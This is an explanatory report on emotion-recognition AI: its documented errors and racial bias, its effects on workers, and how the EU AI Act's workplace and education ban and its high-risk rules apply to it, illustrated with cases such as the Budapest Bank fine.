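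The authority ordered the bank to stop analyzing callers' emotions unless it could make the practice lawful. The bank also had to limit its analysis of employees to what was necessary and tell them about it, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank Stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022). A guide by CMS still lists the fine as Hungary's largest for a data protection violation. The violations in the EDPB summary include secrecy and the lack of any way to object, both of which would have been unlawful even if the software had been right about every caller.

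### Whose faces the software gets wrong

Mistakes do more harm when they repeatedly affect the same people. If an airport's emotion-reading cameras flagged 20% of innocent passengers from one ethnic group and 10% of other innocent passengers, an innocent member of that group would face twice the risk of a search on every trip.

Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, compared the emotion scores that two commercial products, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, gave to photographs of Black and white professional basketball players. Because some players smile more than others, she also compared players with similar smiles.

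On average, Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's product rated them three times as contemptuous, according to The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*. In one pair of photographs, Face++ recognised that both Darren Collison and Gordon Hayward were smiling, but it gave Collison an anger score nearly as high as his happiness score and far higher than Hayward's.

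Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players however much they smiled. Microsoft's product rated Black and white players differently when their expressions were ambiguous, but not when they smiled broadly. A Black job applicant could therefore have avoided Microsoft's error by smiling more than a white applicant had to, which is itself an unfair demand.

Nobody asked the players what they felt, so the study can't show which scores were wrong. Players with similar smiles may also have differed in other ways, such as how they held their brows. And "twice as angry" could mean twice a very small score, so the ratio doesn't show how often a customer would have seen a Black man labelled angry. The study is good evidence that two products on sale in 2018 scored similar smiles differently by race. It provides little evidence about current multimodal models, which need their own audits.

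Training on a more balanced set of faces does not fully correct racial bias in emotion recognition. *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition* (2023) tested this by training models on two face datasets while varying the share of pictures from one race. Changing the share had some effect on how well the models did with that race, but balance alone could not correct other problems, such as bias among the people who labelled the pictures. If raters are too quick to see anger in Black faces, adding more Black faces labelled by those raters will train the same bias into the model.

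Disability can cause errors more directly. A person with facial paralysis may not be able to lift the corners of her mouth, so a system that looks for smiles will underrate her happiness every time. Some autistic people use facial expressions or tones of voice that other people misread, and a system trained on labels from those observers would probably make the same mistakes. Age may also cause errors, since deep lines or a drooping brow can look like a frown.

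These are reasons to expect errors, but their size will differ between products. A vendor's average accuracy is almost useless for estimating that size. If a group makes up 1% of the people tested and the system misreads every member, the average falls by less than one percentage point.

### Workers who have to sound happy

Call centres use software to record and grade how employees handle calls. Some of it also prompts them during the call to sound happier or more empathetic, according to *AB 1883* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a workplace surveillance bill. Other employers use webcams to judge from people's eyes and faces whether they are paying attention.

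Emotional labour is the effort of showing the feelings a job requires, as waiters and nurses often must. In *From Regulation to Support*, Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) review research on emotion technology, including work by Kat Roemmich, Nazanin Andalibi and others. They report that emotion recognition at work may add to this labour, as employees try to match what the organisation expects, and that the burden may be greatest for those with the least power. People also tend to associate the technology with a loss of autonomy and control.

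If the software wrongly classifies a cheerful employee's voice as flat, she has the further burden of exaggerating her cheerfulness until it stops correcting her. Customers may find the exaggeration odd.

Employers have a legitimate interest in how their staff come across, and supervisors listened in on calls long before software could. But a supervisor can hear only a few calls a week and can ask the employee what was going on. Software can grade every call, so sounding tired on any of them can count against the employee.

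Interviews and surveys are a good way to learn whether people feel watched or pressured, but not how often managers discipline someone over a wrong reading, since employees may never find out why they got a bad rating. Shen also raises the possibility that people might start to see their own emotions differently if software repeatedly misreads them, but treats this as an open question.

### What better accuracy would fix, and what it would make worse

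More accurate systems would flag fewer honest travellers as deceptive and fewer calm callers as angry. If developers also closed the gaps between groups, Black applicants would not have to smile more than white ones. These large benefits are the best reason for developers to keep working on the problem.

More accurate emotion inference would reduce mental privacy further, leaving people less able to keep their feelings to themselves. Suppose an employee resents a new shift pattern but says nothing. If the software is often wrong, her manager can't be sure how she feels, but a perfect system would remove that protection. Liu and colleagues note that many people find precise inferences about their emotions uncomfortable and even threatening.

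Accurate readings would also be more useful to someone who wanted to misuse them. The California bill's author wants to stop employers from using surveillance to infer which workers are likely to join a union. Software that could reliably tell who was angry after a pay announcement would help an employer make that inference, but software that guessed at random would not.

Emotional labour could also become more demanding. An employee can get a good rating from today's call-centre software by sounding happy. If her employer could measure felt emotion, she would have to try to feel happy as well.

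### The benefits

The clearest potential benefits are in health care, one of the fields for which lawmakers have made exceptions. Liu and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of technology meant to help with emotions in care. Some tools track distress, anxiety or sadness so that patients and carers can see when someone needs support. Liu and colleagues also see potential for the technology to ease the emotional strain on carers and help patients keep their sense of who they are. Only some of the technology infers emotions from signals such as the face or heart rate, so not all 53 studies tested emotion inference.

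In their review, Liu and colleagues report that tools for tracking and regulating emotions often fail to keep people using them or to show lasting benefits. Many of the tools aimed to reduce negative emotions and increase positive ones, which can be a mistake even when the tool identifies the emotion correctly. A patient who has just had bad news has good reason to be sad, and software that prompts her to cheer up or do a breathing exercise treats her sadness as a fault. But she may also want her doctor to know how bad the last week has been, and a record she chooses to share could help her explain it.

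In autism support, software could help someone who finds faces hard to read by naming the expression on another person's face. It would only need to predict what most observers would see, which multimodal models now do fairly well on clear pictures. The software would still make mistakes, but the user could ask a friend what she was feeling and ignore the label if her answer was different. The person on camera also has a privacy interest and should know that the camera is on.

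## What does the European Union ban?

The European Union bans using AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education, unless it serves a medical or safety purpose. In other settings, it mostly permits the practice, subject to conditions. The ban is in Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists practices that lawmakers considered too harmful to allow even with safeguards. It has applied since 2 February 2025.

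The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an annotated copy of the law. The higher figure applies, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, an article about a newer ban with the same penalty. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million, more than 1,000 times Budapest Bank's fine under data protection law.

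Two days after the ban began to apply, the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved guidelines on all the banned practices. The guidelines give the most detailed examples of what the emotion ban covers. But they are not binding, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out, so a court could disagree with any of them.

### The four conditions

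A practice is illegal under Article 5(1)(f) only if it meets four conditions at once.

The ban covers anyone who places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. Placing on the market means making a system available in the EU for the first time. Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use, or starting to use one's own. A vendor that sells software for reading job candidates' feelings therefore breaks the ban, and so does an employer that runs it. Multimodal models are a harder case, because anyone can ask one whether the person in a photograph looks angry. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that a product on sale may be covered if it is capable of inferring emotions. Taken literally, that could include almost any multimodal model offered to employers, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that depends on the system's purpose.

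To fall under the ban, a system has to infer emotions. Article 5(1)(f) uses those words instead of the Act's defined term, "emotion recognition system". Article 3(39), which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, defines that term to include systems that infer intentions, but only if they use biometric data. The ban mentions neither intentions nor biometric data, but the Commission reads both into it so that the same systems count throughout the Act. This reading extends the ban to systems that infer intentions and excludes those that don't use biometric data.

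Recital 44 supports the Commission's position on biometric data. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the reasons for its rules, and this one warns specifically about inferences from biometric data. But a recital can't override an article, so a judge who relied on the article alone might apply the ban to software that looks for anger in employees' emails.

The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than EU data protection law, which limits the term to data that can establish or confirm who someone is. Under the Act, a heart-rate trace can count even if nobody could be identified from it. Data on a person's walk, eye movements or brain activity can count too.

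The inference must also take place at work or in education. The Commission interprets work to cover contractors, trainees, volunteers, the self-employed and job applicants, wherever they work. It interprets education to cover schools, universities and vocational colleges, online or in person, and people applying for a place.

The last condition is that the system is not intended for medical or safety reasons.

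### Smiles, yawns and keystrokes

Recital 18's examples of emotions include happiness, anger, embarrassment and satisfaction. The recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes "readily apparent" expressions and gestures, unless someone uses them to infer an emotion.

A broadcaster may therefore use software to count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, but not to infer that they are happy. This distinction fits the science well, since a camera can detect a smile far more reliably than the feeling behind it. It protects workers less well. If a supermarket paid cashiers a bonus for smiles per hour, the scheme would seem to escape the ban because the software infers no emotion, yet the cashiers would have to smile at a camera all day. It is also unclear whether the ban applies if the software only counts smiles and a manager infers from a low count that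 a cashier is unhappy.

Vendors cannot avoid the ban by using a different word. The Commission says the ban covers a system that finds someone to be showing an "angry attitude". It probably also covers a system whose vendor claims only that an employee would sound angry to most listeners. This more modest claim, about perceived emotion, is the one such products can best support, but it would not make them legal.

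A vendor might benefit from not mentioning emotions at all. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) gives the example of an interview tool that looks for enthusiasm, confidence, stress or disengagement in candidates' faces and voices. The ban clearly covers this tool, because the guidelines rule out emotion recognition in recruitment. HireVue's old facial analysis instead looked for facial movements that correlated with later job performance. Job performance is neither an emotion nor an intention, so a similar product might fall outside the ban, even though candidates would have much the same reasons to object.

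A driver who yawns on camera and lets his eyelids droop could be tired or bored. His employer may use software to detect fatigue and suggest a break, because fatigue is a physical state. The employer may not normally use the same camera to measure his boredom, because the Commission treats boredom as an emotion. The legal difference depends on what the software is for, and a vendor could sell nearly identical products as fatigue detectors or boredom detectors. A regulator would need to check the system's output and how the employer uses it.

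A careful vendor that claims to measure only arousal faces a similar problem, because the guidelines list "emotional arousal" among the things an exam-monitoring system may not detect. The wristband maker who stopped claiming to detect anger would have a better scientific case, but could still be breaking the law if employers used the product to monitor their staff.

The distinction between typed text and typing rhythm is harder to defend. Suppose an employee writes to a colleague, "I am furious about the new shifts." The ban covers software that infers her anger from the speed and rhythm of her typing, but not software that infers it from her words, because words are not biometric data. Yet her words are much better evidence of how she feels, and she may well mind her employer reading them more than she minds it tracking how she types.

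One argument for distinguishing biometric signals from text is that people choose their words but have little control over their typing rhythm or pulse. An employee who keeps her anger out of an email may not know that her typing has revealed it. This is a reasonable ground for treating biometric signals as more intrusive, but it doesn't help an employee whose employer scans private messages. Data protection law still applies to those messages.

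The Commission's reading of the ban also seems to allow call centres to transcribe their employees' calls and look for emotion in the transcripts, as long as the software ignores tone of voice.

### Two voices on one call

A call centre may not track its employees' anger, but it may track its customers', for example to help staff deal with angry callers. Budapest Bank's nightly list of dissatisfied customers would therefore probably be outside the ban today, though other rules would apply.

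The ban would now apply to the bank's employee ratings if the software inferred an employee's emotions from her voice. It is less clear whether it would apply if the software inferred only the customer's anger and the bank then lowered the employee's rating because of it, since the emotion would be the customer's but the employee would suffer the consequences of a mistake.

The closest guidance concerns cameras that watch football crowds and unavoidably record the stadium's security staff. The Commission considers these cameras outside the ban because their main target is the crowd. Operators must still take steps to avoid screening the staff and ensure that the system does not adversely affect those workers. A bank that rated employees by their customers' anger would find it hard to meet that standard.

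The guidelines contain several other pairs of cases.

| Setting | Outside the ban | Inside the ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online exam | Tracking students' gaze to catch cheating | Also detecting that students are anxious |
| Language-learning app that infers emotions | A learner uses it outside any institution | A school requires students to use it |
| Training for call-centre staff | Only for personal training, with no effect on the job | Results reach HR or affect a promotion |
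| Groups of people | Measuring the general noise and mood of a crowd | Inferring a team's emotional tone from faces and voices on video calls |
| Supermarket cameras | Looking for customers who are about to commit a robbery | Tracking whether employees are happy |

The Commission's allowance for training is generous, because Article 5(1)(f) makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. A trainee who practises with the software is still at work, and the software still infers her emotions. The Commission seems to reason that the software can do little harm if it doesn't affect her job. That is sensible policy, but a court may find it difficult to reconcile with the article's wording.

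### Medical and safety reasons

The Commission reads both exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve a medical device with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. General monitoring of stress or well-being does not qualify, nor does a system meant to detect burnout or depression at work.

That last example is odd because the Commission says elsewhere in the guidelines that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition, and depression is an illness. The Commission may be assuming that a system that detects depression would have to infer sadness or distress first. The example does make sense as a way to protect employees from a boss who wants to know which of them are depressed. Doctors may still use emotion recognition when they examine patients, even though a doctor's surgery is also a workplace.

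The Commission's main example of a medical reason is helping employees or students who have autism, or making work and study more accessible to blind or deaf people. The software might help an autistic employee by telling them that a colleague seems annoyed, but it would do so by analysing the colleague, who may never have agreed to it.

Safety means protecting life and health. An employer may measure the stress or concentration of someone operating a dangerous machine, but may not then use the readings to judge their performance. Preventing theft or fraud does not count as safety, though an employer might contest this because lawmakers gave the term a broader meaning elsewhere in the Act. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act, a "safety function" includes preventing risks to property.

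Even where an exception applies, the employer must show an objective need and check whether something less intrusive would work. It must also limit how long it uses the system and on whom. The guidelines suggest getting a written expert opinion first. Member states may protect workers further, for instance by banning medical uses at work.

### How psychologists' words became law

Recital 44 gives "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion inference as a reason for the ban. It lists three shortcomings: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. In 2019, Barrett and colleagues used almost the same headings for three shortcomings of research on faces.

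The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no such recital and no ban on emotion inference. The European Parliament added both in June 2023, when it adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Amendment 52, which is on EUR-Lex, the EU's online legal database, included a bracketed explanation of each of the three terms that closely followed the psychologists' own.

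| Term | The 2019 review | Parliament's amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited reliability | Emotions are "neither reliably expressed through nor perceived from a common set of facial movements" | Emotions are "neither reliably expressed through, nor unequivocally associated with, a common set" of movements |
| Lack of specificity | There is "no unique mapping" between a facial configuration and an emotion | Expressions "do not perfectly match emotion categories" |
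| Limited generalisability | Researchers have not sufficiently documented and accounted for context and culture | The effects of context and culture "are not sufficiently considered" |

The amendment resembles the review too closely for coincidence, but does not cite it. The Commission's guidelines do cite the review, in a footnote about an article by the American Civil Liberties Union.

Barrett and colleagues described faults in the research, while Parliament's amendment describes faults in "such technologies", a small but important change in meaning. A product that relies on a poorly supported link between faces and feelings does have the same fault as the research. But a gap in the research on culture does not prove that every product fails across cultures. A vendor could, for example, test its own product in ten countries and publish the results.

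The amendment also extended the criticism from faces to voices, heart rate and other bodily signals, which the 2019 review did not examine in the same way. The evidence on heart rate and sweat mostly supports that extension. The evidence on voices is more mixed, because listeners recognize emotions fairly well in acted speech.

"Lack of specificity" is also stronger than the evidence in the review, because Barrett and colleagues mostly graded specificity as unknown for adults' faces. Parliament also complained that expressions do not "perfectly" match emotions, but most medical tests would fail a standard of perfect accuracy.

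The final recital keeps the three terms but drops their explanations, so readers have to consult the amendment or the psychologists' work to learn what they mean. It also omits the review's fourth test, validity, though a lack of validity is arguably the most serious problem for software trained on raters' opinions.

### Why only work and education?

Parliament wanted to ban emotion inference in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education, arguing that unreliable systems were especially open to abuse there. After negotiations with the member states' governments, the ban no longer covered law enforcement or border management. The recital's explanation for banning it in the remaining settings also changed, and now refers to "the imbalance of power in the context of work or education" and the intrusiveness of the technology.

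Unequal power is a good reason to protect employees and pupils. An employee who dislikes being monitored may not be able to afford to quit, and a 12-year-old can't choose another school, whereas a shopper who dislikes the cameras can usually go elsewhere. Employees and pupils may also face the same system every day for years, so a product that misreads someone's face can hurt them repeatedly.

Unequal power does not explain why the ban leaves out border control and policing, which Parliament wanted to include. A traveller facing a border guard has less power than most employees, and so does a suspect in a police interview. Neither can walk away, and an error could lead to the traveller being refused entry or the suspect losing their freedom. The best argument for treating these settings differently is that police and border guards have a public duty to prevent serious harm, while an employer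 has little legitimate need to know how employees feel. But that benefit depends on the systems working, and iBorderCtrl's developers never showed that theirs did.

Suppose the supermarket cameras in the guidelines have the same error rates as the invented airport system, catching 80% of robbers and wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. If one customer in 100,000 is about to commit a robbery, the cameras would flag about 10,000 innocent people for every 100,000 customers, and only about one flag in 12,500 would be right. The Commission asks the shop to have "sufficient safeguards" and to avoid tracking its employees, but it does not treat the weak science as a reason to extend the ban to customers.

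Several groups want to ban much more. The AI Now Institute's *2019 AI Now Report* (2019) called on regulators to ban the technology from all important decisions about people's lives, including setting insurance prices and assessing patients' pain. Amnesty International (2024) asked Dutch regulators to ban it wherever it puts human rights at risk, and warned that repressive governments use it to monitor and criminalise marginalised communities.

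Marda and Jakubowska, of the rights groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, argue that the technology has fundamental scientific flaws wherever people use it. They describe an American security programme that trained officers to spot deception, stress and fear in fleeting facial expressions. Some of the officers doubted its scientific validity, and the US government's auditors called for cuts to its funding. This is a strong example because a security agency has good reason to want such methods to work. Marda and Jakubowska also write that the 2019 review found "no reliable relationship" between faces and feelings, which is too strong if it means no relationship at all, since the review found a weak one.

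The European Commission has considered a wider ban and decided against it for now. It asked the public about the Act in summer 2025 and received 547 responses, according to its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new prohibitions, and many of the suggestions about biometrics were to widen the emotion ban, for example to migration. The Commission replied that it had no empirical evidence that the Act's duties on permitted systems would fail to protect people's rights, but it flagged the issue for further consideration.

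This reply is weak because those duties did not yet apply when the Commission wrote it, so nobody could have had evidence that they were failing. The Commission also searched databases of AI incidents, but the main one relies on public sources such as news reports. People rarely find out that software has misread their emotions, so few of these mistakes would reach the news. It would be fairer to say that the Commission does not know whether the duties will be enough.

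### Is the ban too broad?

Others worry that the ban prevents useful work. When the Dutch data protection authority asked for views on the ban in late 2024, some respondents saw benefits in monitoring stress and adapting lessons to pupils, according to BABL AI's *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban*. Respondents also complained that the law lacked clear definitions. Before the Act existed, the founder of a British emotion-detection company supported AI Now's call for limits but wanted them nuanced enough to let some work continue, according to The Ghanaian Times' *Emotion-detecting tech should be restricted by law*.

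Personalised learning software could help pupils who never get a private tutor if it noticed their frustration and slowed down, as a tutor can. The ban prevents a school from requiring such software even if it only chooses an easier exercise. A school could legally get much of the benefit by using a pupil's answers instead of her face, since three wrong answers in a row are a good reason to slow down whatever she feels.

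Employers can argue that software may be less biased than human interviewers, as the company in Technology's Legal Edge's example hopes. Human interviewers also judge candidates by their faces and voices, and the ban does not affect them. This inconsistency is real, but as with HireVue, it supports structured interviews more than it supports analysing faces.

A third objection is that the science may improve. In an article published alongside the review by Barrett and colleagues, Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and two colleagues argued that large studies of faces, voices, bodies and context could show how much these signals reveal together. If they are right, a vendor may one day be able to show that its product works well in a particular workplace. The product would still be illegal, because Article 5(1)(f) has no procedure for proving accuracy. The Commission reviews the list of bans every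 year but cannot change it without new legislation.

Supporters of the ban can answer that accuracy was never the only concern. In its comments to the Dutch authority, EPIC (2024) discussed the harms of emotion recognition as well as its failure to work. The recital also calls these systems intrusive, and greater accuracy would make them more intrusive. That is a sound reason to keep the ban even if the science improves, but it makes the recital's opening sentences about science less important than they seem.

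### Enforcement so far

The ban began to apply in February 2025, but the Act's rules on enforcing it did not apply until 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Commission reported that member states were still choosing the authorities that would enforce the ban. Most of the governments the Commission consulted saw no need to change the list of bans, partly because they had so little experience with it.

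In *EU AI Act Shock*, the trade publication UC Today names Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission and France's data protection authority, CNIL, as two of the enforcers. It criticises vendors for keeping quiet about the ban instead of recalling products or warning customers.

Denmark has gone further than most. In September 2026 its digital agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices, which covered telemarketing among other industries. Inspectors may have been looking for emotion inference there, since telemarketing companies record many calls and care how both parties sound, but other banned practices, such as manipulation, may equally have been the target.

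EU lawmakers amended Article 5 in July 2026 to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The recitals that explain the amendment discuss only these additions, which took effect on 2 December. There seems to have been no fine or court judgment under the emotion ban yet. An employee who suspects a violation can complain to the national authority.

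## Can a disputed measurement pass the EU's high-risk rules?

Software that infers emotions can probably meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems even if the science behind it is disputed. The provider has to test its product and declare how accurate it is, but the Act does not require the accuracy figure to be about what people feel. A company whose software meets these duties can usually infer its customers' anger without risking a fine, though an employer that infers its staff's anger does risk one.

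Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 1(c), which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, covers "AI systems intended to be used for emotion recognition", to the extent that EU or national law permits their use. Being on the list therefore doesn't make a product lawful. Budapest Bank's secrecy, for example, would still have broken data protection law.

### What the Commission would count

In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The draft repeats the recital's "serious concerns" about the science, then classifies examples of systems.

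Call-centre software is high-risk if it uses callers' tone, pitch and volume to judge whether they are happy or angry, even if the company wants only statistics and never identifies anyone. A smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood from voice or heart rate is high-risk even if nobody else sees the result. Concert cameras that scan faces and voices to find where the crowd is turning aggressive also count, because they assess individuals first. So do police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture". The draft treats this as inferring anger. An officer mainly wants to know whether the person intends to attack, but inferring that intention would count too.

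AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for company, are not high-risk merely because they discuss feelings in text. One that infers feelings from the user's voice or face during a call could be. (The draft cites point 1(b) here, which is about sorting people into categories such as ethnicity, apparently by mistake.)

These examples carry very different risks. The watch's wearer can ignore a reading of "sad", and she knows better than anyone whether it is wrong. If a body camera flags someone as aggressive, that person may face a frightened officer with a gun. The Act still gives both providers the same duties, with some room to match their precautions to the risk.

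The guidelines will not be binding. The Act required the Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, and both Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) give the end of the year as the target for a final version. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

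### A narrow exemption

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk rules. To qualify, a system must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also meet one of four conditions: it does a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decisions, or only prepares for an assessment. The maker of an anger detector might rely on the last condition, arguing that its software merely draws up a list from which an employee decides whom to call.

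That argument fails if the system profiles people, because profiling always makes an Annex III system high-risk. Profiling means automatically evaluating something about a person, such as their behaviour, from their personal data. Ranking named customers by how angry they sound very likely counts as profiling. The argument is stronger for a camera that reports only that one block of seats is getting restless, but the Commission's concert example suggests that it would still fail. Human involvement, such as having a person make the final decision, does not affect the classification, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*.

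A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the product, and must register the system in an EU database. In July 2026, amendments in the Official Journal of the European Union deleted two items from that entry, including the provider's short summary of its reasons for using the exemption. Authorities can still ask for the full reasoning, but journalists and rival companies will not be able to read the summary in the database.

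### What applies now, and what waits until 2027

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. One reason was the lack of harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply with the duties they cover. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

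Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted the duties to start only after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready. Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on a fixed date, which prevents slow standards work from delaying the law further. But the duties may start before anyone has agreed how to measure compliance.

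If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a model before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, such as police body cameras, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Vendors with a mediocre anger detector therefore have a reason to launch it early and avoid significant design changes. Few may benefit for long, because vendors usually update AI products often, but it is unclear whether retraining the same network on new calls would count as a significant change.

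Article 50(3) requires anyone who uses an emotion recognition system professionally to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that date for Article 50 as a whole, and Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the Omnibus postponed only the part on marking AI-generated content. Police are exempt where the law permits them to use the system against crime.

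Notice is useful whether or not the software is accurate, because a caller who knows about the software can complain or write a letter instead of calling. But the article does not require the company to disclose an error rate, so she may assume that the software works.

The grace period also makes it unclear whether this duty applies to older high-risk systems. Its wording exempts them from "this Regulation", apart from the bans, so read literally it exempts them from Article 50(3) too. The recital that explains the grace period refers only to the rules for high-risk systems. Limiting the exemption to those rules makes more sense, but a vendor's lawyer could argue for the literal reading.

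### One anger detector, three accuracy figures

Suppose a company sells software that flags angry callers so that a senior agent can take over. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* requires the system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and the instructions for use to state that level and the relevant metrics. The article sets no minimum and does not specify who should supply the labels. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks, not to impose one.

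The provider tests the software on 1,000 calls, and it flags 140 of them. The figures are invented.

| What the labels record | Calls labelled positive | Of these, flagged | Accuracy | Share of flags that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most raters thought the caller sounded angry | 100 | 80 | 92% | 57% |
| The caller said afterwards that she had been angry | 100 | 50 | 86% | 36% |
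| The caller filed a complaint within a month | 30 | 18 | 87% | 13% |

In the first row, the software matches the raters on 80 angry calls and 840 others, or 920 out of 1,000. The provider will probably declare this 92%, because it is the highest figure and uses the cheapest labels. The figure is accurate for perceived emotion, but a buyer could easily take it to mean that 92 of every 100 flagged callers are angry. Even the raters would judge only 57 of them to be angry, and only 36 would say they were angry themselves.

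Accuracy is also a poor metric for anything rare. A program that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate against both the raters' labels and the callers' own reports, and it would beat the real product when measured against the callers' reports.

A demanding assessor could read "appropriate" as requiring a test that matches the provider's claim. If the provider says its software finds callers who sound angry to most people, raters' labels are the right test and the product may deserve to pass. If the provider promises to show how customers feel, the assessor could reject the 92% because agreement with raters doesn't establish their feelings. A lenient assessor could accept the 92% in both cases without clearly breaking the rule.

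### The other duties

Autischer and colleagues list the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency towards deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Some of these work much better than others when nobody agrees on the right answer.

Article 10 requires data to be as free of errors as possible. An assessor can spot a corrupted recording, but will find it harder to decide what counts as an error when six raters hear anger and four hear frustration. The article also requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This requirement is more useful, and it is the closest the Act comes to addressing construct validity. If a provider has to write "we assume that callers who sound angry to three paid raters feel angry",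 the assessor has a specific claim to challenge.

The Omnibus lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider could use that data to find that its software disagrees with the raters more often about callers from one ethnic group, but not to detect a bias that the raters share.

Risk management depends least on the labels, because a provider can assume that many readings are wrong and limit their consequences. Wrongly flagging a calm caller does little harm if the flag only sends them to a senior agent, but the same mistake costs someone money if the bank also uses the flag to decide who gets a refund. The provider could forbid that use in its instructions.

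An authority could use the documentation and logs to trace where the labels came from and to see which calls the software flagged and how it classified a customer, but not to determine whether the classification was right.

Article 14 requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and be able to override it. A supervisor who replays a call flagged as angry can judge whether the caller sounds angry, but her judgment is just one more rater's opinion. She learns more by asking the caller what the problem is, which a police officer with only a few seconds to react to a body camera's alert doesn't have time to do.

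### Who checks the figure

The Act has two forms of conformity assessment. In "internal control", the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out. The other form involves a notified body, an outside organisation officially authorised to assess products.

For most Annex III systems, including hiring software, providers check their own compliance. The rules for biometric systems, which include emotion recognition, are stricter. The European Commission's *Article 43* lets a provider choose this self-check, called internal control, only if it has applied harmonised standards or, where available, common specifications issued by the Commission. If neither exists, or if the provider has followed a standard only in part, it must use a notified body of its choice.

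The anger detector would need an outside assessment if the duties applied today, because most standards are unfinished. The Omnibus also gives emotion recognition its own code in the list of areas that notified bodies can seek approval to assess, so that an organisation with expertise only in fingerprints does not certify anger detectors.

Once the standards are ready, the same provider can follow them and assess itself. The content of the standards may matter more than the wording of the Act. If a standard requires companies to report agreement with raters but doesn't address felt emotion, a provider that reports its 92% will be presumed compliant without any outsider having to examine the labels. Self-assessment would be much less worrying if the standard required evidence for the exact claim in the brochure.

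### A trial run on an art installation

Autischer and colleagues tried to certify the emotion recognition software for RIOT, the installation whose film responds to visitors' faces. They had no harmonised standard to follow, so they used an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue covers six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They had time to assess only reliability and fairness.

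The software's first version sorted faces into anger, fear, surprise and calm, and it matched the label 54% of the time. But its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% that an even split across the four categories would give. The training pictures were also mostly of white people and came with no information on race, age or gender, so nobody could check for differences between groups.

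The researchers built a larger network, added a third dataset and simulated poor lighting and head coverings. They used another program to estimate the race, age and gender of the people in the pictures. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the assessment's 60% minimum, and confidence rose to 79%. The software was right about nearly 70% of Caucasian faces, 67% of Asian faces and 62% of African-American faces, and the researchers considered this gap acceptable. For people aged 70 and over, it was right 46% of the time. The researchers did not fix this because they could not find more pictures and because older people were not the installation's main audience, but they said that other uses would require a fix before certification.

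They concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria in both areas, but that meeting them did not amount to legal compliance, because the catalogue is neither a harmonised standard nor one of the Act's assessment procedures. They also acknowledged that they were assessing their own work.

The exercise improved the software and shows that duties like these can be worthwhile even when the underlying science is weak. But "accuracy" throughout meant agreement with the labels in face datasets, not with what anyone felt. The higher confidence is also not entirely an improvement, because if both averages cover the same pictures, the new version's average confidence is about ten percentage points higher than its accuracy.

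### Lie detectors for police and border guards

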